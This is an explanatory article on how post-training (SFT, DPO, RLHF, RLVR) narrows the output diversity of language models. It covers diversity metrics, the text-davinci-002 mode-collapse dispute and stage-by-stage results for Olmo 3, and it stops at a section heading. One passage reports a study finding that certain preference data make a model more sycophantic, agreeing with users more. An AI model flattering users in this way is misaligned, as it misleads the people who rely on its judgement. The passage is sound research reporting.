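# Base and preference-tuned language models compared on diversity, novelty and commitment

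## What is being compared and how variety is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers train one in two broad phases. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, which includes all later training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The result is the tuned model.

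Researchers have compared base and preference-tuned models to find out what post-training changes besides usefulness. They ask whether the tuned model writes less varied text, says less that is new, expresses a narrower range of opinion, or avoids taking positions. A measurement that suits one of these questions can be useless for the others.

### From base model to assistant

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one complete process for training an assistant from raw text. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 or 32 billion parameters. The base model is pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and finally trained for a shorter stage on long documents. The developers included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining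 mix to prepare the model for post-training. So "base" here means "before post-training", and the base model has already trained on some assistant-like text.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on prompts paired with example answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the model now learns to predict the answer given the prompt. People or another model may write the example answers.

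Preference tuning comes next and relies on comparisons, since it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to such comparisons. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, built theirs by giving a copy of the base model a single number as its output and training that number to be higher for the preferred answer. They then trained the SFT model to produce answers $y$ to prompts $x$ that earn a high value of

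$$R(x,y) = RM(x,y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{RL}(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{SFT}(y|x)\big).$$

Here $RM$ is the reward model's score, and the second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the answer distribution of the model in training ($\pi_{RL}$) has moved from that of the SFT model ($\pi_{SFT}$). Kirk and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. The penalty matters for variety because, with $\beta$ at zero, a model could maximize its score by always giving its single highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

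Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of data without a separate reward model. For each pair it increases

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{+}|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^{+}|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^{-}|x)}\right),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the preferred answer, $y^{-}$ the rejected one, $\pi_{ref}$ the model at the start of the stage, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, counting both from where they started.

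The newest common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program scores the model's answers. It suits tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code with tests. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists the RLVR training material for the 32-billion-parameter model of the previous Olmo generation as the mathematics collections GSM8K and MATH, plus prompts with constraints the answer must satisfy.

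Olmo 3 has two lines of training, each of which applies SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. One produces Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before the final answer, and the other produces Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. The RL-Zero models come from applying RLVR to the base model without SFT or DPO first.

The two kinds of model also need different prompts. Given only the sentence "Write a poem about rain", a base model may well continue with another writing exercise, because such sentences tend to appear in lists of exercises. Researchers therefore write a prefix that the desired text would naturally follow, such as a title and an opening line, or an invented dialogue in which a user has just put the request to a helpful assistant. A tuned model gets the request inside its chat template, the fixed markers around user and assistant turns that it was trained with. The two models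 so seldom receive exactly the same string, and the difference in input can itself affect how varied the outputs are.

### Three designs

The easiest comparison is between a base model and the tuned model made from it, when the developer has already released both. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, so any difference in their outputs must come from post-training or from how the researchers prompted and sampled them. The pair alone cannot show which stage of post-training caused the difference. Developers also do not always release both models, and Ettinger and colleagues point out that the widely used Qwen 3 32B has no released base model.

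Stage-by-stage comparisons need checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves during training. Olmo 3's checkpoints are public. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 of them at the 7-billion-parameter size: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero variants. A change between the SFT and DPO checkpoints belongs to the DPO stage, meaning the DPO method together with the data the developers used for it. Think and Instruct are not fully separate lines, because Instruct's SFT stage starts from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model.

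In the remaining design, the researchers train the models themselves, so they also control the data. Kirk and colleagues started from LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it to summarise Reddit posts, using roughly 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT and 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. Their second task, following instructions, reused models from AlpacaFarm, a research framework, so only the summarisation task strictly fits this design. They also included a control called best-of-N, in which they drew 16 answers from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward score. This applies the reward model without reinforcement learning, which helps to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the optimisation.

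*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* studies both a series of models from a controlled fine-tuning setup and some open-weight models. The drawback of controlled setups is that university groups can rarely afford to train at the scale, or with the variety of data, used for a commercial assistant.

### One prompt or many

Ask a model for a joke sixteen times and the sixteen jokes may be nearly identical. Ask it for essays on sixteen topics and every essay may open the same way. Both are failures of variety, but they call for different samples. Kirk and colleagues give the standard notation. For each of $N$ prompts, draw a set $O_i$ of $K$ answers, and let $D$ be any measure of the diversity of a set. Then

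$$\text{PerInput} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{CrossInput} = D\big(\{O_1[1], \dots, O_N[1]\}\big),$$

where $O_i[1]$ is the first answer to prompt $i$. They used 500 prompts and 16 answers to each.

A model that gives one fixed answer to each prompt, each unlike the rest, has no per-input diversity but may still score near the top on across-input diversity. Karouzos and colleagues measure per-input diversity, which matters to anyone who draws several answers to the same prompt and hopes that they differ. Guo, Shang and Clavel, in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, measure across-input diversity because they study general habits of language over thousands of texts. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also distinguishes variety in the finished outputs from variety in the model's predictions for a single next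 token.

The way the software picks each token affects how much of a model's potential variety appears in its outputs. Temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results to add up to one. Temperatures below 1 favour the most likely token, and temperatures above 1 even out the odds. For example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 stay the same at $T=1$, but become about 0.91 and 0.09 at $T=0.6$, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at $T=2$. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws only from the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. Karouzos and colleagues used temperature 0.6 with $p=0.95$ for every model, although the recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0.

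### Measures of variety

The oldest measures count word sequences. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. The distinct score, also called unique-n, is the number of different n-grams in the outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. "The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so its score is 0.8 for $n=1$. These scores measure lexical diversity and do not account for meaning.

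Their weakness is length. The longer a text runs, the more often words recur, so long answers score lower even when the writer's habits stay the same. Guo and colleagues deal with this by scoring a fixed-size random sample of 40,000 n-grams from each model. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, changed the denominator instead. Their expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) divides the number of distinct n-grams $N$ by the number that pure chance would produce if every item in a vocabulary of size $V$ were equally likely. The chance that a given item never turns up in $C$ draws is $((V-1)/V)^C$, so

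$$EAD = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

With the vocabulary of 30,522 tokens that Liu and colleagues used, the denominator is about 984 for a text of 1,000 tokens, close to the plain token count. For 100,000 tokens it is about 29,400, so the long text is no longer penalised for its length. The calculation assumes that all words are equally likely, which is not true of real language, and Liu and colleagues present this assumption as an idealisation. When they asked crowdworkers to rate the variety of responses from ten dialogue systems, the adjusted score followed the ratings more closely than the plain one. The rank correlation was 0.62 against 0.42 on one dataset of everyday conversations, and the gap was much smaller on film subtitles.

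Two answers can share hardly a word and mean the same thing. To measure semantic diversity, researchers pass each output through an embedding model such as Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$ the mean pairwise distance is

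$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

Karouzos and colleagues use this version. Guo and colleagues halve the distance to keep it from exceeding 1, so 0.30 in the first study is equivalent to 0.15 in the second. To measure variety in grammar, Guo and colleagues also use a parser to turn each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations, then average the distances between trees.

Embeddings capture topic better than disagreement. "The mayor resigned on Monday" and "The mayor did not resign on Monday" will probably land close together. To detect such differences, researchers use a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a model that estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, average the result over both orders of each pair and then over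 all pairs, and subtract that average from 1. A score near 0 means that the outputs all imply one another, a score near 1 means that they are logically unrelated, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments. Kirk and colleagues use the same idea. Because the classifiers were trained on single sentences, both studies apply them to sentences taken from the outputs rather than to whole answers, and Karouzos and colleagues exclude program code.

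When outputs fall into a few categories, as with survey options or coin tosses, variety can be measured without a measure of distance. If a share $p_i$ of the answers carries label $i$, the entropy is $-\sum p_i \log p_i$. For sixteen replies to a yes-or-no question, an even split gives an entropy of 0.69 and a fifteen-to-one split gives 0.23. The exponential of entropy is easier to read because it behaves like a count. The even split has 2 effective answers, and the fifteen-to-one split has about 1.26. Ecologists have long used this number to say how many species a habitat effectively contains.

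Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, carried the ecologists' count over to items that have no labels, only degrees of similarity. Put the similarities of $n$ outputs into a table $K$ with $n$ rows and columns, where each output has similarity 1 with itself, and divide the table by $n$. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which record how much of the whole each independent direction of variation accounts for, are never negative and add up to 1. They can therefore stand in for the label shares:

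$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

For two outputs with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Two near-paraphrases with $s=0.9$ have eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.05. The entropy is $0.049+0.150=0.199$ and the score is $e^{0.199}\approx1.22$, so the pair counts as little more than one output. With $s=0.2$, the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.673, and the score is about 1.96, so the pair counts as nearly two outputs.

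The Vendi score runs from 1, when all outputs are identical, to $n$, the number of outputs, when none resembles any other. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of such measures, places it among those that describe the whole distribution of a dataset. This is its advantage over an average of pairwise distances. Suppose a large sample divides into equal-sized groups, with identical items within each group and nothing in common between groups. As the number of groups rises from two to four to eight, the average distance between randomly drawn items rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and approaches 1, while the Vendi score rises from 2 to 4 to 8.

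The Vendi Score is only as good as the similarities used to compute it. Karouzos and colleagues use the same Sentence-BERT similarities for it as for their mean distance, and they warn that the two measures should therefore be expected to agree and that their agreement is not independent confirmation. Friedman and Dieng also recommend reporting a measure of quality with the score, since sixteen strings of gibberish would score as highly diverse. Some studies count only the outputs that pass a quality check.

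Measuring novelty requires comparing a model's outputs with existing text. Every measure so far compares the outputs only with each other, so a model that recited sixteen poems from memory, each by a different poet, would score well on all of them. Only that comparison with existing text could show that nothing in the poems was new.

### Positions and commitment

Karouzos and colleagues note that the statistical spread their measures capture is not the same as a range of viewpoints. Answers can vary widely in phrasing and examples yet never include one side of a dispute. Studies of opinion therefore tend to use labels, such as the options of a survey question, and compare the model's distribution over them with people's.

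Commitment covers three things that researchers can measure separately. One is whether an answer chooses a side. A rater or a classifier marks each reply to a contested question as for, against or neither, where "neither" includes refusals and replies that describe both positions without choosing one. The measure is the share of replies marked for or against. If the format forces a choice between two options, "neither" is unavailable, and the result shows only which way the model leans when it has to answer.

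A model keeps a side if its position stays the same when the question is reworded. To test this, a researcher asks the same question in several wordings, and may also reverse the order of the options or negate the claim. A model that agrees with a statement and then with its opposite has chosen a side each time but has not kept it. Repeating one wording sixteen times does not test this, because an answer can be stable for one wording and change with the next.

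A third property is hedging, the use of words such as "perhaps" and "may" or phrases that distance the writer from a claim. Researchers can count these words and phrases or have a rater judge how confident a text sounds. A model's essays can hedge in every paragraph and still take the same side each time. One-letter answers to multiple-choice questions leave no room for hedging. Most studies measure only one of the three properties.

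Low variety does not imply commitment. If sixteen replies all say there are good arguments on both sides, their label entropy is zero, just as it would be if all sixteen said yes. Sixteen firm answers split evenly between yes and no have the highest entropy that two labels allow, even though each takes a position.

Measured variety also depends on whether the prompt names a perspective or style. Default behaviour is what a model does when the prompt names neither, and steerability is how well it adopts one on request. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* uses a single model to simulate a population of individuals, either by raising the temperature or by adding context to the prompt, such as a person's demographic attributes. Raising the temperature makes default behaviour more random, while adding a demographic description tests steerability.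 A model with a narrow default may still do well on the steerability test.

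## The first comparisons, 2022 to 2024

### The text-davinci-002 dispute

A 2022 post on an online forum compared text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, with davinci, OpenAI's older base model. When given the question "Are bugs real?" several times at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 kept answering, in nearly the same words, that there was no one answer. Davinci continued the same question in many different ways. The post called the loss of variety "mode collapse", a term researchers already used for image generators that end up producing only a few kinds of picture, and attributed it to RLHF.

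The contrast was easier to measure with random numbers. When the prompt asked for an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight excess on 42, while text-davinci-002 peaked strongly at 97. The author also tested whether tuning had simply lowered the model's effective temperature. If it had, sampling at a higher temperature should have restored the variety. At a temperature of 1.4, the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon became nonsense.

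Part of this was overstated. A reader who repeated the test with the bare question found that text-davinci-002 began with "Yes" about 38% of the time and with the "no simple answer" formula about 36% of the time. The same reader argued that some loss of variety was intended, because a useful assistant that assigns 80% probability to a claim should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time.

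The more serious mistake was assuming that RLHF had produced text-davinci-002. The author and many readers assumed this because OpenAI's paper on its instruction-following models described RLHF, and its documentation gave text-davinci-002 the same family name as the models in that paper. In late November 2022, OpenAI published documentation showing that it had instead trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. It had used reinforcement learning against a reward model to train text-davinci-003, which came out after the post. Readers also pointed out that davinci was the wrong base model for the comparison, since text-davinci-002 descended from code-davinci-002. This error may have mattered less, because the two base models gave similar distributions of random numbers.

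A reply on the same forum then tested code-davinci-002 (the base model), text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 (the RLHF model) by computing the entropy of their answers to requests for a random number. The RLHF model did not concentrate its probability on 97. Across four prompts, the base model was not consistently the most varied, and on another prompt it had the lowest entropy of the three. The original post had also reported that text-davinci-002 kept ending a comic story with the narrator walking out. The reply got that ending from untuned davinci in six of ten completions, but sampled at temperature 0.3, which makes any model's output less varied.

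The reply addressed the random-number evidence better than the wider suspicion, because the entropy of a single number cannot reveal narrowing that builds up over a whole text. Participants knew of an OpenAI model that had been trained too hard against a reward for positive sentiment, and whose stories all arrived at a wedding party. Such a model can have normal entropy for each token, with many possible wordings at every step, and still end every story in the same place. Some users also found the poems of text-davinci-003 more uniform than those of text-davinci-002, the reverse of the random-number result.

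Correcting text-davinci-002's label to supervised fine-tuning still leaves the cause of the difference unclear. Raters had chosen which model outputs went into the training data, so human preferences shaped the model without any reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the company knows what the training consisted of, so comparing the two models reveals little about the effect of a training method.

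### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues cited the 2022 speculation about mode collapse and tested it on their summarisation models. For the RLHF stage they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a model in small steps. Besides LLaMA, they trained five sizes of OPT, a family of open base models, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

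LLaMA's sixteen summaries of a single post were much less varied after RLHF, both in word sequences (the expectation-adjusted distinct score) and in meaning (the Sentence-BERT distance). There was no meaningful difference when variety was measured by the inference classifier, which detects entailments and contradictions. Kirk and colleagues published the LLaMA scores only as charts but gave exact figures for OPT. The table shows the Sentence-BERT distances, where a higher number means more variety.

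| OPT size | One post, SFT | One post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF | Different posts, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 350 million | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

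Diversity among summaries of a single post drops sharply. A distance of 0.06 means that the summaries have an average cosine similarity of 0.94. The largest OPT model's word-sequence score fell even further, from 0.79 to 0.07. A model that wrote exactly the same summary sixteen times would score about 0.06, because roughly one n-gram in sixteen would be new. After RLHF, the largest model was therefore close to repeating itself word for word, even at temperature 1.

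The result across different posts is much weaker. Kirk and colleagues found that LLaMA's outputs varied slightly less after RLHF, and presented this as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF pulls a model towards one style whatever the input. The OPT figures support that claim less well as the models grow. The gap is 0.10 at 125 million parameters and disappears by 6.7 billion. The largest RLHF model scores slightly above best-of-N, the control without reinforcement learning.

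For LLaMA, the best-of-N control had about as much variety across posts as plain SFT, or more, on the word-sequence and meaning measures. Kirk and colleagues concluded that use of a reward model could not by itself explain the drop under RLHF. But they reported best-of-N only across different posts, and the large drop was among answers to a single post, where best-of-N might well have reduced variety too. Suppose the SFT model gives two answers equally often and the reward model scores one of them higher. Best-of-16 returns the other only if all sixteen draws produce it, a probability of about 0.000015. So the experiment leaves open how much of the near-repetition comes from the reward and how much from reinforcement learning.

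According to GPT-4, which Kirk and colleagues used in place of human raters, the narrower RLHF models also wrote better summaries than the SFT models. This held both for Reddit posts like those in the training data and for news articles unlike them. With LLaMA, best-of-16 scored higher still on both, but it required generating sixteen summaries for every one it kept.

Kirk and colleagues ran only initial diversity tests on the second task, instruction following, and saw no meaningful differences between the models. They suspected their measures, which suit short outputs, and noted that RLHF models tend to write longer answers. Another possible reason is the training data. The SFT model for this task, which came from AlpacaFarm, had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI had trained by RLHF. If RLHF had narrowed those answers, the SFT model could have inherited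 the narrowness, leaving less variety for further RLHF to remove.

Kirk and colleagues mainly compared SFT with RLHF. On one summarisation task, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, they found that reinforcement learning removed most of the variety that SFT had left among summaries of the same post. They did not report the diversity of untuned LLaMA or OPT, so their figures cannot show whether SFT had already narrowed the base model's output.

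### Why optimising a reward should narrow the output

A short derivation explains why one might expect this. Take a single prompt and write $r(y)$ for the reward of answer $y$. RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the distribution $\pi$ over answers that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{SFT}(y)}.$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each SFT probability by an exponential of the reward and dividing by the total $Z$, so that the results add up to one:

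$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{SFT}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. If the penalty measures distance from the base model instead, the same result holds with the base model's probabilities in place of $\pi_{SFT}$.

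The exponential narrows the distribution of answers. Suppose the SFT model gives two answers half the time each, their rewards differ by 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The higher-scoring answer's probability grows by a factor of $e^{5}$, about 148, relative to the other's, so the 50/50 split becomes 99.3/0.7. In the reward model that Kirk and colleagues trained, a gap of 0.5 means that raters are predicted to choose the higher-scoring answer about 62% of the time. A mild majority preference can therefore make one answer almost certain. At $\beta=1$, the optimum in this example would be 62/38, the same as the predicted split among raters. At $\beta=0.05$, the weight used in the main experiments, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

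The KL penalty limits how much RLHF changes a model, but the limit can be loose. The reply in the text-davinci-002 dispute acknowledged this, though it argued that the penalty should keep the model's entropy close to that of the model it started from. In the example above, a model that always gave the better answer would have a KL divergence of $\log 2\approx0.69$ from the SFT model. Multiplying by 0.1 gives a penalty of about 0.07, while the average reward rises by 0.25, so the model scores higher on the training objective if it gives up the second answer almost entirely.

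Optimisation does not always narrow the output. Answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so if every good poem earned the same score, the variety among good poems would not change. When the reward favours a rare answer, the output can become more varied. With SFT probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the same gap of 0.5 in favour of the rare answer, the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ is about 40% and 60%. The argument for narrowing therefore depends on reward gaps that are large compared with $\beta$, among answers that the SFT model already gives often. These gaps can be small in absolute terms. At $\beta=0.05$, a gap of 0.1 changes the odds more than sevenfold.

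The formula also implies that a heavier penalty should keep the optimum closer to the SFT model. In the two-answer example, the better answer's share falls from almost 100% at $\beta=0.05$ to 73% at 0.5 and 62% at 1. Kirk and colleagues tested this by training LLaMA summarisation models with penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. They hoped to trade some quality for variety, but higher weights gave less variety among summaries of a single post, and the summaries were generally worse.

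The case of the rare answer does not explain why this result differs from the prediction, because the SFT model was itself highly varied and a model pulled back towards it should have regained variety. A likelier explanation is that training with the heavier penalties did not reach the optimum. The formula describes the best possible distribution, while PPO moves towards it through a limited number of updates based on sampled answers, and in these experiments the first 80% of the network's layers stayed frozen. The fall in quality without any gain in variety is at least compatible with training that went wrong, but Kirk and colleagues did not establish a cause or offer a theoretical explanation for their diversity results. The derivation gives a good reason to expect narrowing, and the summarisation experiment found it, but the one result that bears directly on the role of the KL weight contradicts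 the formula.

### Tokens, whole texts and prompts

The dispute over text-davinci-002 was partly about the difference between a narrow choice of next token and a narrow range of finished texts. In *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately after each step of post-training and found that SFT and reward-based training affected them differently. Both sides of the dispute may therefore have observed a real effect, since a model can keep its token-level entropy while its outputs become more alike. Karouzos and colleagues describe the work as attributing the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step, a claim they could later re-examine in their own stage-by-stage study of Olmo 3.

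A comparison on one prompt is weak evidence, however many outputs the researcher draws from it. More draws make the estimate for that prompt more precise but add nothing about other prompts. For example, when the 2022 post on text-davinci-002 was being prepared, its author changed the request for a random number into an imitation of a Python session, and text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly than davinci did. A researcher who used only that prompt would have concluded that tuning increases variety.

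## Tracing diversity through the training stages of Olmo 3

The summarisation experiments of 2023 left open how much variety SFT removes from a base model. Karouzos and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 base model and later checkpoints on 15 tasks. In three of them, the model summarises Reddit posts (TL;DR) or news articles (CNN/DailyMail and XSum). In HumanEval and MBPP it writes short programs, and in CRUXEval it works out what a given program does. GSM8K contains school arithmetic, MATH-Algebra and MATH-Geometry harder problems, and TruthfulQA questions that invite a common misconception. Alpaca consists of general instructions, WildBench of requests from real users, WritingPrompts of story ideas, and PRISM of conversations on contested topics. IFEval consists of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required format.

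For most tasks, they sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They deleted the Think models' written-out reasoning before measuring anything, so the results cover only the final answers.

Averaged over the tasks, the base model's sixteen answers had a Vendi score of about 3.4, meaning they were about as diverse as 3.4 completely different answers. The finished Think and Instruct models scored about 1.8. On WritingPrompts, the score fell from 6.9 to 2.6 for both models. On GSM8K, it fell from 2.1 to 1.3 for Think.

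### Three lines, three sets of data

Think's SFT data consist of about 2.3 million worked examples written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Its DPO stage uses about 200,000 pairs made by delta learning, which takes the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, so nobody has to judge the answers. The RLVR stage then uses about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty.

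Instruct's SFT data are about as large, at 2.2 million examples, but they come from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and leave out the reasoning. Its DPO stage has about 260,000 pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 delta-learning pairs and another 125,000 that a GPT model judged. The delta-learning pairs use Qwen3-32B as the strong model and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the weak one.

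Four of the six RL-Zero models were each trained with a different reward, for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture, and the other two come from longer runs on mathematics and code.

Think and Instruct go through the same methods in the same order, so the method alone cannot explain a difference between them. The difference could come from the data, but it could also come from Instruct's second round of SFT. Instruct starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, so it has one more round than Think.

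### Losses at each stage

The table shows changes in Sentence-BERT distance, as percentages of the base model's distance. The average covers all 15 tasks.

| Task | Think: SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| WritingPrompts | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
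| XSum | −80 | −6 | +6 | 20% | −37 | −44 | 0 | 18% |
| CRUXEval | −60 | −8 | +6 | 38% | −9 | −63 | −3 | 26% |
| GSM8K | −64 | −6 | 0 | 30% | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45% |

Instruct's SFT column compares the checkpoint with the base model rather than with Think-SFT, where its training began. On the way to the final Instruct model, average diversity falls from the base model's 100% to 38% after Think-SFT, rises to 62% after a second round of SFT (Instruct-SFT), then falls to 39% and finally 34%. Karouzos and colleagues describe Instruct-SFT as more varied than Think-SFT on every task, but their per-task figures show the reverse on IFEval and WildBench.

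They credit the recovery mainly to Instruct's wider range of sources, but acknowledge that retraining an already narrowed model could also have contributed. The evidence so far compares two fully trained model lines, so separating these explanations would require training the base model directly on Instruct's SFT data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a controlled test of this kind for sycophancy. Starting from the same SFT model, it compares DPO on the delta-learning pairs alone with DPO on the GPT-judged pairs alone, and finds that the delta-learning pairs make the model agree with users more.

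DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, even relative to what each had left (23 of 62 points against 4 of 38). Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has narrowed, the preferred and rejected answers both lie close to what it already writes, so DPO has little to change. This explanation is incomplete, because the answers in delta-learning pairs come from other models and it is unclear how close they are to Think's own output. Also, the model equals the reference model when DPO begins, so both log ratios in the DPO objective are zero and every pair has the same weight, however narrow the model is. Narrowness might still affect training through the rest of the gradient, but the study did not measure gradients.

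The description of Instruct as narrowing at DPO fits six of the 15 tasks, including the news summaries and the two sets of MATH problems. On the other nine, the gap in diversity between the base model and Instruct-SFT is larger than the drop at DPO. These nine include WritingPrompts, PRISM, Alpaca and WildBench, the tasks closest to ordinary open-ended use.

The results on PRISM also fit poorly with the explanation based on data. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep loss there to its having only two teachers, yet Instruct, with its broader sources, also ends at 22% of the base model's diversity. They conclude more generally that the data affect when and how sharply a model narrows, while both lines end at similar levels.

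RLVR made Think's answers slightly more varied, mostly on code and summaries, and Instruct's slightly less varied. Think's small gain does not mean that RLVR generally restores variety. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) evaluated Tülu 3.1, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, on competition mathematics problems. The model after RLVR solved more problems than the DPO checkpoint it came from when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256, as one would expect if RLVR had made the usual solutions more reliable and the unusual ones rarer.

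The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, partly because their training changed them little. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranges from 50% to 61%, close to the base model's 56%, while Think reaches 93%. Despite the high average, some losses were large. On Alpaca, RL-Zero-General's answers beat the base model's in 77% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 mini, but its embedding distance was 0.155, compared with 0.319 for the base model. RL-Zero-IF, trained on instruction following, lost nearly as much diversity on the same task and wrote worse answers than the base model. So reinforcement learning can reduce a model's diversity without SFT or DPO before it, whether or not quality improves.

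### More varied words, more similar stories

On WritingPrompts, the expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that tuned models express the same content in varied words. But the same pattern would also appear if the base model repeated itself within each story.

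EAD pools the n-grams from all sixteen outputs, so it penalises repetition within a story just as it does repetition across stories. Suppose each story repeats a single 20-word sentence 35 times, with a different sentence in every story. Only about 3% of the five-word sequences are distinct, so lexical diversity is very low, even though the stories have nothing in common and their embeddings may lie far apart.

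Low temperatures encourage such loops, and Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6. When they reran the base model at its recommended settings, temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.7, its EAD on WritingPrompts was 0.36, which closes about a fifth of the gap to Think. The rerun also used a stricter top-p cutoff, so the effect of temperature alone could be larger.

The pattern across tasks also suggests that repetition lowers the base model's EAD. Its EAD is lowest on WritingPrompts, PRISM and WildBench, where the models write the longest answers, and highest on XSum, where answers are short. There the score falls after tuning, from 0.67 to 0.59 for Think and 0.48 for Instruct. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that base models given only a story idea often produced repetitive text or something other than a story. Low temperature probably accounts for part of the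 base model's low EAD and repetition for much of the rest, but Karouzos and colleagues did not measure repetition within outputs. The jump to 0.80 is therefore poor evidence that Think varies its wording more from one story to the next.

Sampling the base model at a low temperature did not create the gap in semantic diversity. At the recommended settings, its embedding distance on WritingPrompts was 0.59, even further from Think's 0.20. But Karouzos and colleagues did not run the tuned models at a higher temperature, so the size of the gap with every model at 1.0 is unknown. Both finished models wrote less varied stories than the base model, but GPT-4.1 mini preferred their stories in more than 97% of comparisons.

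The PRISM results also bear on whether tuned models lose variety of opinion. On the inference measure, where scores above 1 mean net contradiction, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues interpret Instruct's score as a loss of variety in stance as well as form. However, the differences are small, and the method compares sentences by position, so the third sentence of one answer is compared with the third sentence of another even if they address different points. Karouzos and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether Think's contradictions come from different stances or from incoherence. The results support the claim that answers became more alike in content, but they do not show which opinions disappeared.

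### Wrong answers removed, correct answers narrowed

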